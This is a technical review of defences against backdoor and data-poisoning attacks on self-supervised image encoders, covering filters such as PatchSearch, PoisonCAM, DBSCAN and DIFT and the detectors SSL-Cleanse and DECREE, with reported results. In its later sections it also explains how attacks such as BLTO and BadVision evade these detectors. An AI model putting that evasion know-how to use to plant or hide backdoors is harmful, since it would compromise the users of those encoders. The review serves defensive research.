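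On CIFAR-10, ABCS kept about 55% of the images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. The highest attack success rate was 5.7%, for Adap-Blend, and clean accuracy matched that of undefended training. ABCS also worked on Tiny-ImageNet, where DBD had failed completely. The comparison comes from ABCS's designers. Both datasets contain small images, so the results provide little evidence about training on large photographs.

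T-Core, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, is for users who can't train a whole encoder, which DBD requires. With a frozen encoder, poisoned and clean images can overlap in the final layers, so T-Core starts with a small number of images that there are strong grounds to trust. For each class, it clusters the network's outputs at several layers and considers only images that fall in the largest cluster at every one. Among these, it prioritises images whose nearest neighbours within the class stay the same from layer to layer. This rule assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each class, but it doesn't rely entirely on a single layer to separate them.

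All three successors need a label for every image they check, so they can help someone who trains a classifier on suspicious labelled data, but not someone who has only unlabelled images and wants a clean encoder.

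## Filtering the training images by cluster and retraining the encoder

An organisation that holds the pretraining images can try to identify the poisoned ones, delete them and train a new encoder on the rest. Several research groups have found poisoned images without labels by using the encoder that those images corrupted.

### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues designed PatchSearch, which they describe in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, to counter SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack by Saha and colleagues. The patch fills only about 5% of the image but largely determines its representation, so poisoned images tend to land near each other. PatchSearch exploits both facts:

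1. The defender trains an encoder on the whole suspect dataset and uses k-means to sort the representations into 1,000 clusters.
2. For a given image, the defender looks for the patch that did most to put it in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for showing which parts of an image drive a classifier's decision, normally needs a classifier trained on labels. PatchSearch uses the cluster centres as the classifier's weights instead. The defender then cuts out the 60×60-pixel square where the Grad-CAM values are highest.
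3. The defender pastes that square onto 1,000 test images. These come from near the centres of their clusters, so they are hard to dislodge. The poison score is the number of test images that move into the cluster the square came from.
4. The defender repeats this for more images, concentrating on suspicious clusters. Each round scores two random images per cluster, gives the cluster the higher of the two scores and drops the lowest-scoring quarter of clusters. The rounds score 2,000 images, then 1,500, then 1,125 and so on, or about 8,000 in total.
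5. The defender takes the 20 highest-scoring patches and trains a small network to recognise them. The positive examples are training images with one of these patches pasted on, and the negative examples are the training images as they stand. Some negatives are really poisoned, so the defender leaves out the highest-scoring tenth and stops training early.
6. The defender deletes every image that the network flags and trains a new encoder on what remains.

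With $c(x)$ for the cluster of image $x$, $t_i$ for the patch cut from image $x_i$, $x \oplus t_i$ for $x$ with that patch pasted on, and $X^f$ for the test images, the score in step 3 is

$$s(x_i) = \left|\{x \in X^f : c(x) \neq c(x_i) \text{ and } c(x \oplus t_i) = c(x_i)\}\right|.$$

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. They poisoned 0.5% of the images, or about 650, which is half of the target class. With a ResNet-18 encoder trained by BYOL, PatchSearch found 98% of the poisoned images and deleted fewer than 500 clean ones. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for an encoder trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

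At a poison rate of 1%, every image of the target class carries the trigger, so a perfect filter removes the whole class from pretraining. In a larger encoder, ViT-B, overall clean accuracy dropped by only 0.6 points, but the number of clean images that the classifier mislabeled as the target class rose from about 15 to 43, out of 4,950.

The method also worked when the attacker pasted five triggers on each image, used larger triggers, or targeted a class that appeared only in the downstream task. The defender doesn't know the trigger's size, but can try several patch sizes and keep the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average.

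PatchSearch works badly when the encoder has only partly learned the backdoor. With ResNet-18 and MoCo-v2, where the attack succeeded just 14% of the time, only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues instead searched with a ViT-B encoder, which learns the backdoor more readily, and then trained ResNet-18 on the filtered images, which reduced attack success to 0.8%. The search took 1.5 hours on four GPUs, compared with about 16 hours to train the ViT-B encoder, so most of the time goes to training twice. The paper's appendix suggests that the first encoder need not finish training, because the attack often reaches roughly its final strength well before the end.

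### PoisonCAM

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) argues that Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong part of the image. Its method, PoisonCAM, hides parts of the image and checks whether the image changes cluster. If a trigger has put a picture of a ship in the rottweiler cluster, covering the trigger should return the picture to the ship cluster.

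For each image, PoisonCAM makes 256 copies and blacks out a random 60×60 square in each. Most squares miss the trigger, so most copies stay in one cluster. A mask $m_j$ gets a score $a_j$ of 1 if it moves the image out of that cluster. Otherwise, $a_j$ is the copy's distance from the cluster centre, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the 256 copies. Each pixel $p$ then gets the average score of the masks that covered it:

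$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_{j} m_j(p)\,a_j}{\sum_{j} m_j(p)},$$

where $m_j(p)$ is 1 if mask $j$ covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. On a 224×224 image, about 18 masks cover each pixel. If 15 of them move the image to another cluster and the other three score 0.4, the pixel scores 0.9. PoisonCAM takes the square with the highest total as the candidate trigger and then continues much as PatchSearch does, with the same kind of pasting test, search and final network.

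Both groups tested ViT-B encoders trained with MoCo-v3 on ImageNet-100. The figures below are percentages averaged over ten target classes, except for the number of images removed. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter removed, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned.

| Filter | Poison rate | Recall | Precision | Images removed | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
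|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, designers' own test | 0.5 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 1,567 | 34.5 → 0.8 | 70.6 → 70.2 |
| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 0.5 | 84.4 | 5.4 | 12,808 | 38.8 → 4.8 | 69.3 → 66.9 |
| PoisonCAM | 0.5 | 98.7 | 49.3 | 1,571 | 38.8 → 0.7 | 69.3 → 69.7 |
| PatchSearch, designers' own test | 1.0 | 99.0 | 59.5 | 2,368 | 51.2 → 1.5 | 70.7 → 70.1 |
| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 1.0 | 99.0 | 20.9 | 10,741 | 50.4 → 2.0 | 69.2 → 67.4 |
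| PoisonCAM | 1.0 | 99.1 | 64.3 | 2,215 | 50.4 → 1.1 | 69.2 → 69.2 |

PoisonCAM's results are almost the same as those originally reported for PatchSearch. Its advantage depends entirely on Qian and colleagues' rerun of PatchSearch, which deleted a tenth of the dataset at the lower poison rate. They used the official code but had to train their own encoders because the originals were not public. It is hard to tell whether the encoders or the Grad-CAM step caused the difference. Either way, a defender who downloads PatchSearch may not get the published accuracy.

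The PoisonCAM paper's main comparison, 96% accuracy against 3% for PatchSearch, measures how many of the top 100 patches contained the trigger for a single target class, rottweilers. The gap is less impressive than it sounds, because retraining after PatchSearch still cut attack success for that class from 63.9% to 0.4%. The PatchSearch rerun failed on other classes, notably laptops, where attack success remained at 24.5%.

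Tejankar and colleagues also found that changing the augmentation greatly reduces attack success, even without a filter. i-CutMix pastes a random crop from one training image onto another, which makes the encoder less likely to rely on any small region. At 0.5% poison, it reduced attack success on ViT-B from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy by five points. Adding PatchSearch reduced attack success to 0.4%.

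### Triggers that cover the whole image

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM assume that the trigger is a small object in one place, but CTRL's pattern covers the whole image. A 60×60 mask hides only about 7% of the pattern in a 224×224 image, so masking should rarely change the image's cluster. Pasting a 60×60 piece of the pattern onto another image should also have little effect. Li and colleagues designed CTRL so that the attacker can use a weak trigger in the training images and a stronger one at test time, so a filter has to find the weak version. Tejankar and colleagues say that their defence is only for patch attacks.

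How much this matters depends on whether whole-image triggers work under realistic training, and CTRL's often doesn't. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* tested CTRL on ImageNet-100 with four training methods at a 0.5% poisoning rate, and found a success rate of at most 4.7%. The main reason seems to be Gaussian blur, a common augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, leaving out the blur raised CTRL's success rate from 22% to 81%.

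*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack, BLTO, which trains a network to add a faint change to the whole image. This process simulates the victim's training, including its augmentations. At a 1% poisoning rate, BLTO succeeded 96% to 99.8% of the time on ImageNet-100, and blur did not weaken it. The change differs from image to image, so a filter's final network has no fixed pattern to learn.

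*Noisy Alignment* reports lower success rates for BLTO on ImageNet-100, between 32% and 78% at 0.5% poison. It also reports that BLTO's changes fool clean CIFAR-10 encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because they make images look like the target class to the encoder. Sun and colleagues report about 10% for a clean encoder, so the two papers may have measured different things. If the higher figure is right, much of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 does not depend on a backdoor, and filtering the training images would not prevent that part.

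Whole-image triggers can also defeat filters that don't search for patches. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) presents a trigger that subtly shifts an image's colours. ASSET, a filter that tries to make a model behave differently on poisoned and clean images, caught only 7% of the CIFAR-10 images that carried this trigger.

### Filtering by density

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), by the group that designed CTRL, proposes a filter that makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. It reports that triggered images overlap with the target class in representation space but are packed much more tightly than clean images of any class. A defender can therefore delete unusually dense clusters and retrain.

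Li and colleagues mainly used DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm with two settings, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a minimum count $N_{\min}$. It treats an image as part of a dense region if at least $N_{\min}$ images lie within $\varepsilon$ of it, and it joins neighbouring dense regions into clusters. To choose $\varepsilon$, the defender computes each image's average distance to its $N_{\min}$ nearest neighbours, sorts and plots these averages, and finds the sharpest bend in the curve, which here was at 0.3.

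They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. Without a defence, their frequency-based attack succeeded 98% of the time when 1% of the training images were poisoned. The numbers of missed images below follow from the detection rates and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Poison rate | $N_{\min}$ | Poisoned images found | Poisoned images missed | Clean images deleted | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
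|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | about 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | about 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | about 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | about 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

The lower setting of $N_{\min}$ deletes a tenth of the clean images but brings attack success close to the 10% expected by chance. The higher setting keeps the clean images but leaves a usable backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they have no direct way to tell which setting is better.

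OPTICS, an algorithm related to DBSCAN but less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images when 1% of the training set was poisoned, and deleted no clean ones. It took 1.5 hours, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN. DINOv3's pretraining set is more than 30,000 times as large as CIFAR-10, so even if the running time grew only linearly with the number of images, OPTICS would take years on the same machine.

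Density filtering might also work against BLTO. Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's poisoned images spread out less during training than CTRL's, which should make them easier to find. They tested seven defences, but not density filtering.

### When a filter misses some of the poison

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail. In the last row of the table, the filter caught 97.8% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time with the remaining images, about 55 out of 50,000. The damage doesn't depend only on how many images the filter misses, since 100 missed images at the lower poison rate did less. The images that escape a density filter at the higher rate may be more effective, or the difference may come from variation between training runs.

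Filtering can miss more poisoned images against the patch attack and still work. PatchSearch missed roughly 13 of 650 in the BYOL test, and the retrained encoder was almost as safe as a clean one. Against stronger patch attacks, the filter can miss fewer. The attack in *Noisy Alignment* succeeds more than half the time on ImageNet-100 with 0.2% of the images poisoned, or about 250. If an attacker poisoned 0.5% of the images, a filter that caught 60% of the poison would still leave about 250 poisoned images.

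Encoders trained on captioned images could be much harder to protect. When 0.5% of the images in ImageNet-100 are poisoned, PatchSearch's best published recall is 98.8%. A filter with that recall would leave 0.006% poison, six times the share that was enough for an attack to work in the case *DEFUSE* cites. Attacks on captioned data work differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests filtering alone would have to be nearly perfect.

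### DIFT

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls filters that use methods such as DBSCAN and OPTICS "rudimentary" because they rely on clustering alone and either miss too many poisoned images or take too long. DIFT also looks for dense groups, but checks them against trusted images and acts before training has finished.

After each pass through the data, DIFT measures the distance from every image's representation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and selects the images with the smallest distances. Some clean images are also tightly packed, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted images from every class. A clean image should lie near the trusted images of some class, so DIFT treats candidates far from all of them as poisoned. It keeps only the images that both tests flag repeatedly, until the list stops changing. It then uses label spreading, which passes a label from known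 examples to similar ones, to find poisoned images that the strict tests missed.

DIFT next fine-tunes the encoder on the $n$ images it has caught, in order to break up their cluster. With $h_i$ for the representation of image $i$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert h_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes the poisoned images apart, and the second stops their representations from growing without limit. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. Training then continues on the remaining images with the learning rate reset.

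Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT on CTRL, SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder, each at a 1% poisoning rate. Their main results are for CTRL. The table gives ranges of attack success rates, in percent, across SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. The pruning in the fourth column removes channels of the retrained network that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input.

| Dataset | No defence | DBSCAN and retraining | DBSCAN, retraining and pruning | DIFT |
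|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0 | 47.4–52.4 | 13.1–27.7 | 1.5–2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2 | 63.0–74.7 | 29.8–35.3 | 0.0–0.7 |
| ImageNet-100 (64×64 pixels) | 49.1–67.1 | 37.1–48.8 | 19.2–27.7 | 3.6–5.3 |

DIFT lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points on the CIFAR datasets and by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100.

The comparison probably understates how well DBSCAN can work. DBSCAN left 47.4% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, which is close to Li and colleagues' result with $N_{\min} = 100$, but their better setting left 13.3%. The table also omits OPTICS, which found nearly all the poison in Li's test. Still, DIFT's advantage is large on all three datasets.

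Much of that advantage comes from the fine-tuning. Without it, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. By the time DIFT finds the poisoned images, the encoder has already learned the backdoor, and further training on clean images does little to remove it. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem but takes more compute.

Li's finding that poisoned images overlap with the target class also seems to conflict somewhat with DIFT's use of trusted images. If the overlap were close, poisoned images would lie near the target class's trusted images and pass as clean. But in Zhu's SimCLR test on CIFAR-10, they lay well away from every class. Trigger strength may explain this, since a very strong CTRL trigger pushes images away from the target class. If so, an attacker might be able to evade the check with a weaker trigger.

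DIFT also needs a few labels, for 100 trusted images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on the hundred-class datasets. A defender without labels could try using clusters in place of classes, but the poisoned images might form their own cluster and would then look normal.

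## Finding a hidden trigger by clustering unlabelled images

SSL-Cleanse, by Zheng and colleagues, requires only the encoder and some unlabelled images, so someone who has downloaded an encoder and can't filter its pretraining images can still use it. It groups the images by representation and checks whether a small pattern can move images from the other groups into one of them. DECREE, the detector in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), doesn't group the images. It searches for a single small pattern that makes the encoder give all images nearly the same representation.

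Both detectors use trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that has the same effect as the trigger. Researchers first developed it for classifiers trained on labels.

### Trigger inversion in a labelled classifier

Much of this work follows Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019. As Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) explain in *UNICORN*, Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker turns an image $x$ into

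$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot t.$$

Here $t$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its original value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1.

For each class, the defender adjusts $m$ and $t$ until stamped images from other classes end up in that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. A large enough pattern can fool any classifier, for example a whole picture of a cat pasted over a ship. But if the model has a backdoor for "cat", a small patch is enough, so the mask for "cat" comes out much smaller than the rest.

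A defender could train a classification head on a suspect encoder and scan the finished classifier this way. Both groups tried it, and it worked only when the head's training data contained the target class. Feng and colleagues built a BadEncoder backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Neural Cleanse, which treats a score above 2 as suspicious, gave 2.18 for a head trained on SVHN, but 1.49 for one trained on traffic signs and 1.23 for one trained on STL-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it missed CTRL even when the head and the encoder had trained on the same dataset. The method also doesn't apply when someone uses CLIP to classify images by comparing them with sentences, because there is no head to scan.

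### Turning unlabelled images into pseudo-classes

SSL-Cleanse has no class labels, so it uses clusters of images as pseudo-classes. It runs the unlabelled images through the encoder and groups the representations with K-means. K-means starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each representation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

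K-means requires choosing the number of clusters, $K$, in advance, but the number of classes in an unlabelled dataset is unknown. SSL-Cleanse therefore tries several values of $K$ and computes the silhouette score for each. This is the same score that activation clustering uses, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ averaged over all images. With more than two clusters, $b$ is an image's average distance to the nearest other cluster. An image with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 0.5. A negative score means the image is closer to another cluster than to its own.

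SSL-Cleanse then looks for the knee of the curve, the point after which larger values of $K$ bring little improvement. The standard method, Kneedle, rescales $K$ and the scores to the range from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the ends of the curve, and picks the $K$ where the curve is furthest above the line.

Looking for the knee in the raw scores gave 20 clusters on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to noise in the representations. When they first averaged each score with its neighbours, typically in a window of three, the estimate rose to 100.

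An invented example shows how averaging can move the knee. Suppose the score at $K = 40$ is too high by chance:

| $K$ | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Height above the line | 0 | **0.44** | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Average of three scores | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
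| Height above the line | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | **0.22** | 0.17 | −0.46 |

The knee is at 40 in the raw scores and at 100 in the averaged ones. The average at 140 is low because the method fills in a zero for the missing neighbour at each end of the list. A defender should therefore try values well beyond any plausible number of classes.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on $K$, the number of clusters. With the unsmoothed estimate of $K$, SSL-Cleanse classified about 50% of ImageNet-100 encoders correctly as clean or backdoored, which is no better than chance because half of them were clean. Smoothing the estimate with a sliding window raised accuracy to 80%. Zheng and colleagues could tell that 100 was a good estimate only because ImageNet-100 was already sorted into 100 classes. A defender with unlabelled images can't check the estimate this way. Other clustering algorithms have a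 similar problem. DBSCAN needs a density radius instead of $K$, and Mean Shift needs a kernel width.

### Two searches for each pseudo-class

For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse repeatedly draws one image $x$ from inside it and another from outside, and stamps the outside image with a trial trigger to get $\tilde{x}$. It then adjusts the trigger to bring the two representations closer together. It runs two such searches, with separate masks and patterns, which minimise

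$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = -\cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{magnitude}} = -\cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\odot t\rVert_1 .$$

The cosine term favors triggers that make images outside the cluster resemble those in it. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values over all pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly large triggers are penalized. $\lambda$ starts at 0.01 and changes during the search.

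The size loss suits patches such as SSL-Backdoor's, which change a few pixels completely, while the magnitude loss suits triggers such as CTRL's, which change every pixel slightly. In a single-channel image of 32×32 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a solid white 5×5 patch has a mask size of 25 and a magnitude of 25. A faint pattern with a mask value of 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels has a mask size of about 102, so the size loss would penalise it heavily. If the pattern's pixel values average 0.1, its magnitude is only about 10. The defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so SSL-Cleanse checks both.

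### The anomaly index

The two searches give every cluster a mask size and a magnitude. SSL-Cleanse looks for outliers in each list with the anomaly index

$$M(x_i) = \frac{|x_i - \operatorname{median}(x)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}\big(|x - \operatorname{median}(x)|\big)}.$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. If a cluster's trigger is much smaller than the others and its index is above 2, SSL-Cleanse reports a backdoor and identifies that cluster as the likely target.

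Suppose ten clusters have mask sizes of 60, 62, 58, 61, 59, 63, 57, 60, 61 and 12. The median is 60. The distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 1 and 48, and their median is 1.5. The last cluster's index is therefore 48 / (1.4826 × 1.5) = 21.6, which is far above the threshold, while the next highest index is 1.3.

The same numbers show how a false alarm can arise. If the last mask were 55 in size instead of 12, its index would be 2.2 and the encoder would count as backdoored, although 55 is hardly unusual. When most clusters have masks of very similar size, a small difference is enough to cross the threshold.

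### When a cluster doesn't match the target class

K-means may merge the target class with other classes. If two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.8 and two images of different classes 0.2, the true trigger raises the average similarity between an outside image and a pure target cluster from 0.2 to 0.8. If the cluster is half aeroplanes (the target) and half ships, a triggered image resembles only the aeroplanes, so the average rises to 0.5. In a cluster split equally among five classes, it rises to 0.32. Because the true trigger now raises the average less, the search may settle on a larger pattern that raises it more.

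This probably explains why detection failed with 20 clusters on ImageNet-100, where each cluster would hold about five classes. Merging two classes may do little harm. In the ten-mask example, the target's mask could grow from 12 to 55 and still be an outlier. But if the median absolute deviation were 15 instead of 1.5, only masks smaller than about 15.5 would be outliers, so growth from 12 to 20 would hide the backdoor.

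Splitting the target class harms detection less. If the class splits into two clusters, each with a mask size of 12, the median stays at 60, the median absolute deviation rises to 2, and both clusters have an index of 16.2. A split would hide the backdoor only if the target's fragments made up a large share of all the clusters.

There may also be no target cluster. The defender's images might include no aeroplanes, or the attacker's target might appear only in a later task, like the house number in Feng and colleagues' test. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that defences based on pseudo-labels work only for a closed, finite set of classes, while a general encoder serves users whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

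### The test on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues trained 600 clean ResNet-18 encoders and 600 backdoored ones, using BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.33% of them correctly (80.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.17% on ImageNet-100). Each row below covers 150 backdoored and 150 clean encoders.

| Dataset | Attack | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
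| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 99 | 14 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 112 | 14 | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 108 | 22 | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 131 | 24 | 85.7% |

In total, SSL-Cleanse found 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders (75%) and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones (12%). The training method made little difference. SSL-Cleanse did better against CTRL than against the patch attack, so the magnitude search seems useful.

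The false alarms would be a serious problem if few encoders were backdoored. If one in a hundred were, SSL-Cleanse would correctly flag 75 out of 10,000 encoders and wrongly flag about 1,220, so only one flagged encoder in 17 would have a backdoor. A defender should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much clean accuracy a healthy encoder loses in the removal step, which retrains it to ignore the detected triggers.

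False alarms were more common on ImageNet-100 (15% of clean encoders) than on CIFAR-10 (9%), as expected when more clusters are tested, since each could be an outlier by chance. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clusters would fall far enough below the median to trigger an alarm, and with 100 clusters about 90% of clean encoders would trigger at least one. Real mask sizes evidently vary less at the lower end. Still, a defender whose images call for 1,000 clusters might see more false alarms than Zheng and colleagues did.

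They also varied the number of unlabelled images, using CTRL and BYOL. Each setting covers 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders.

| Dataset | Result | With 5% of the training set | With 8% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored encoders found | 56% | 74% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean encoders flagged | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct overall | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| ImageNet-100 | Backdoored encoders found | 76% | 80% | 86% |
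| ImageNet-100 | Clean encoders flagged | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| ImageNet-100 | Correct overall | 82% | 83% | 85% |

More data improved detection, especially on CIFAR-10, where 5% is only 2,500 images, but it didn't reduce false alarms. Small differences here mean little, because two tests of the same CIFAR-10 setting gave different results. The main test found 36 backdoored encoders with 4 false alarms, and this one found 38 with 8.

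With 10% of ImageNet-100, or about 12,700 images, detection took roughly 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. This is much less time than training an encoder takes, but it grows with the number of clusters because each one needs two searches. Zheng and colleagues' design allows the images to come from outside the pretraining set, but these experiments measured the images as a share of the training set, so they are weaker evidence of how well detection works for a defender whose images show different things.

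### DECREE's single search

DECREE exploits the tight cluster that BadEncoder's triggered images form. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

A backdoored encoder therefore has a small, dense region that an image can reach with a small change. DECREE looks for that region without knowing what it stands for. It takes a batch of $N$ unlabelled images, stamps them all with the same trial trigger, and solves

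$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(\tilde{x}_p), f(\tilde{x}_q)\big) > 0.99 .$$

The method looks for the smallest mask that makes the encoder produce nearly identical outputs for all the stamped images. It then divides the mask size by the maximum possible for the input and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a 32×32 colour image, the divisor is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so a mask size of 114 gives 0.037.

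The threshold allows for fairly large patches. Feng and colleagues tried triggers covering 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, and DECREE's results ranged from 0.012 to 0.049. They think the search can succeed with less than the full trigger because the encoder learns only part of it.

In tests on 444 encoders, including CLIP image encoders with 38 million weights, DECREE found 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. All three misses came from an attack on captioned data. The attack targeted a set of captions instead of one image, which made the representations of images with the trigger less concentrated.

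DECREE also needs few images. Its results barely changed when Feng and colleagues cut the number from 1,000 to 50. It also still separated clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders when the images came from STL-10.

| | SSL-Cleanse | DECREE |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern it looks for | One that moves images into a given cluster, for every cluster | One that makes all images alike |
| Test for a backdoor | A trigger much smaller than those of the other clusters | A mask below 10% of the largest possible input |
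| Names a target | Yes, as a cluster | No |
| Running time reported | About 20 minutes (ImageNet-100) | 15 to 20 seconds (CIFAR-10) |
| Attacks in its main test | SSL-Backdoor and CTRL | BadEncoder and an attack on captioned data |
| Backdoored encoders found | 75% | 99% |
| Clean encoders flagged | 12% | 2% |

DECREE was tested on easier attacks, so the accuracy figures don't show that it is the better detector. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only backdoored encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%. The SSL-Backdoor encoders in Zheng and colleagues' removal tests had success rates of 32% to 48%.

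### Why DECREE misses many data-only attacks

Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which is the accuracy a detector would get on a balanced test by calling every encoder clean. They argue that these attacks add the trigger only to images of the target class during training, so adding it to other images doesn't reliably give them similar representations. If the trigger doesn't create a dense region of representations, DECREE needs a large pattern to make all the images' representations similar, as it does with a clean encoder.

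Feng and colleagues report the same failure in their appendix, where SSL-Backdoor and CTRL both scored about 0.23, but they explain it differently. DECREE looks for strong attacks, and their SSL-Backdoor encoder had an attack success rate below 10%. DECREE also looks for patches, while CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image. They also tested CorruptEncoder, which poisons only data but is much stronger and uses a patch, and DECREE detected it with a score of about 0.08. So DECREE can detect some backdoors even when the attacker has no control over training.

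The mixing formula that Li and colleagues use to explain CTRL suggests a further reason. It treats a triggered image's representation as a blend, with a share $\alpha$ from the trigger and $1-\alpha$ from the original image. For two unrelated images whose representations are at right angles to each other and to the trigger's, the similarity after adding the trigger is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

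This is 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.94 at $\alpha = 0.8$, and reaches 0.99 only at about $\alpha = 0.91$. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that CTRL works best at intermediate values of $\alpha$ and fails when the trigger overwhelms the image. A CTRL backdoor can therefore work well even though its triggered images are too varied to meet DECREE's condition.

### How newer attacks fare against the detectors

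Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by spreading out the representations of triggered images. They modified BadEncoder to penalize similarity between these representations and averaged the results over ten encoders for each setting. A weak penalty raised DECREE's score from 0.056 to 0.084, still below the threshold under which DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored. A stronger one raised it to 0.14, but attack success fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker could hardly avoid detection while keeping a high success rate.

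*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, an attack that avoids this trade-off. It keeps the triggered representations concentrated but makes them harder to reach with any pattern other than the real trigger. During training, the attacker runs a search much like DECREE's and trains the encoder to represent images with the resulting pattern as a clean encoder would. On two large encoders that provide visual input to language models, BadVision's DECREE scores were 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders. The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

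DECREE did catch BadEncoder on both of these encoders. BadEncoder succeeded about 99% of the time on EVA, so catching it there is good evidence that DECREE's approach works on large encoders, including one trained without contrastive learning. The result on the other, a CLIP encoder, is less informative because BadEncoder succeeded only about 2% of the time and badly damaged the encoder's ordinary representations.

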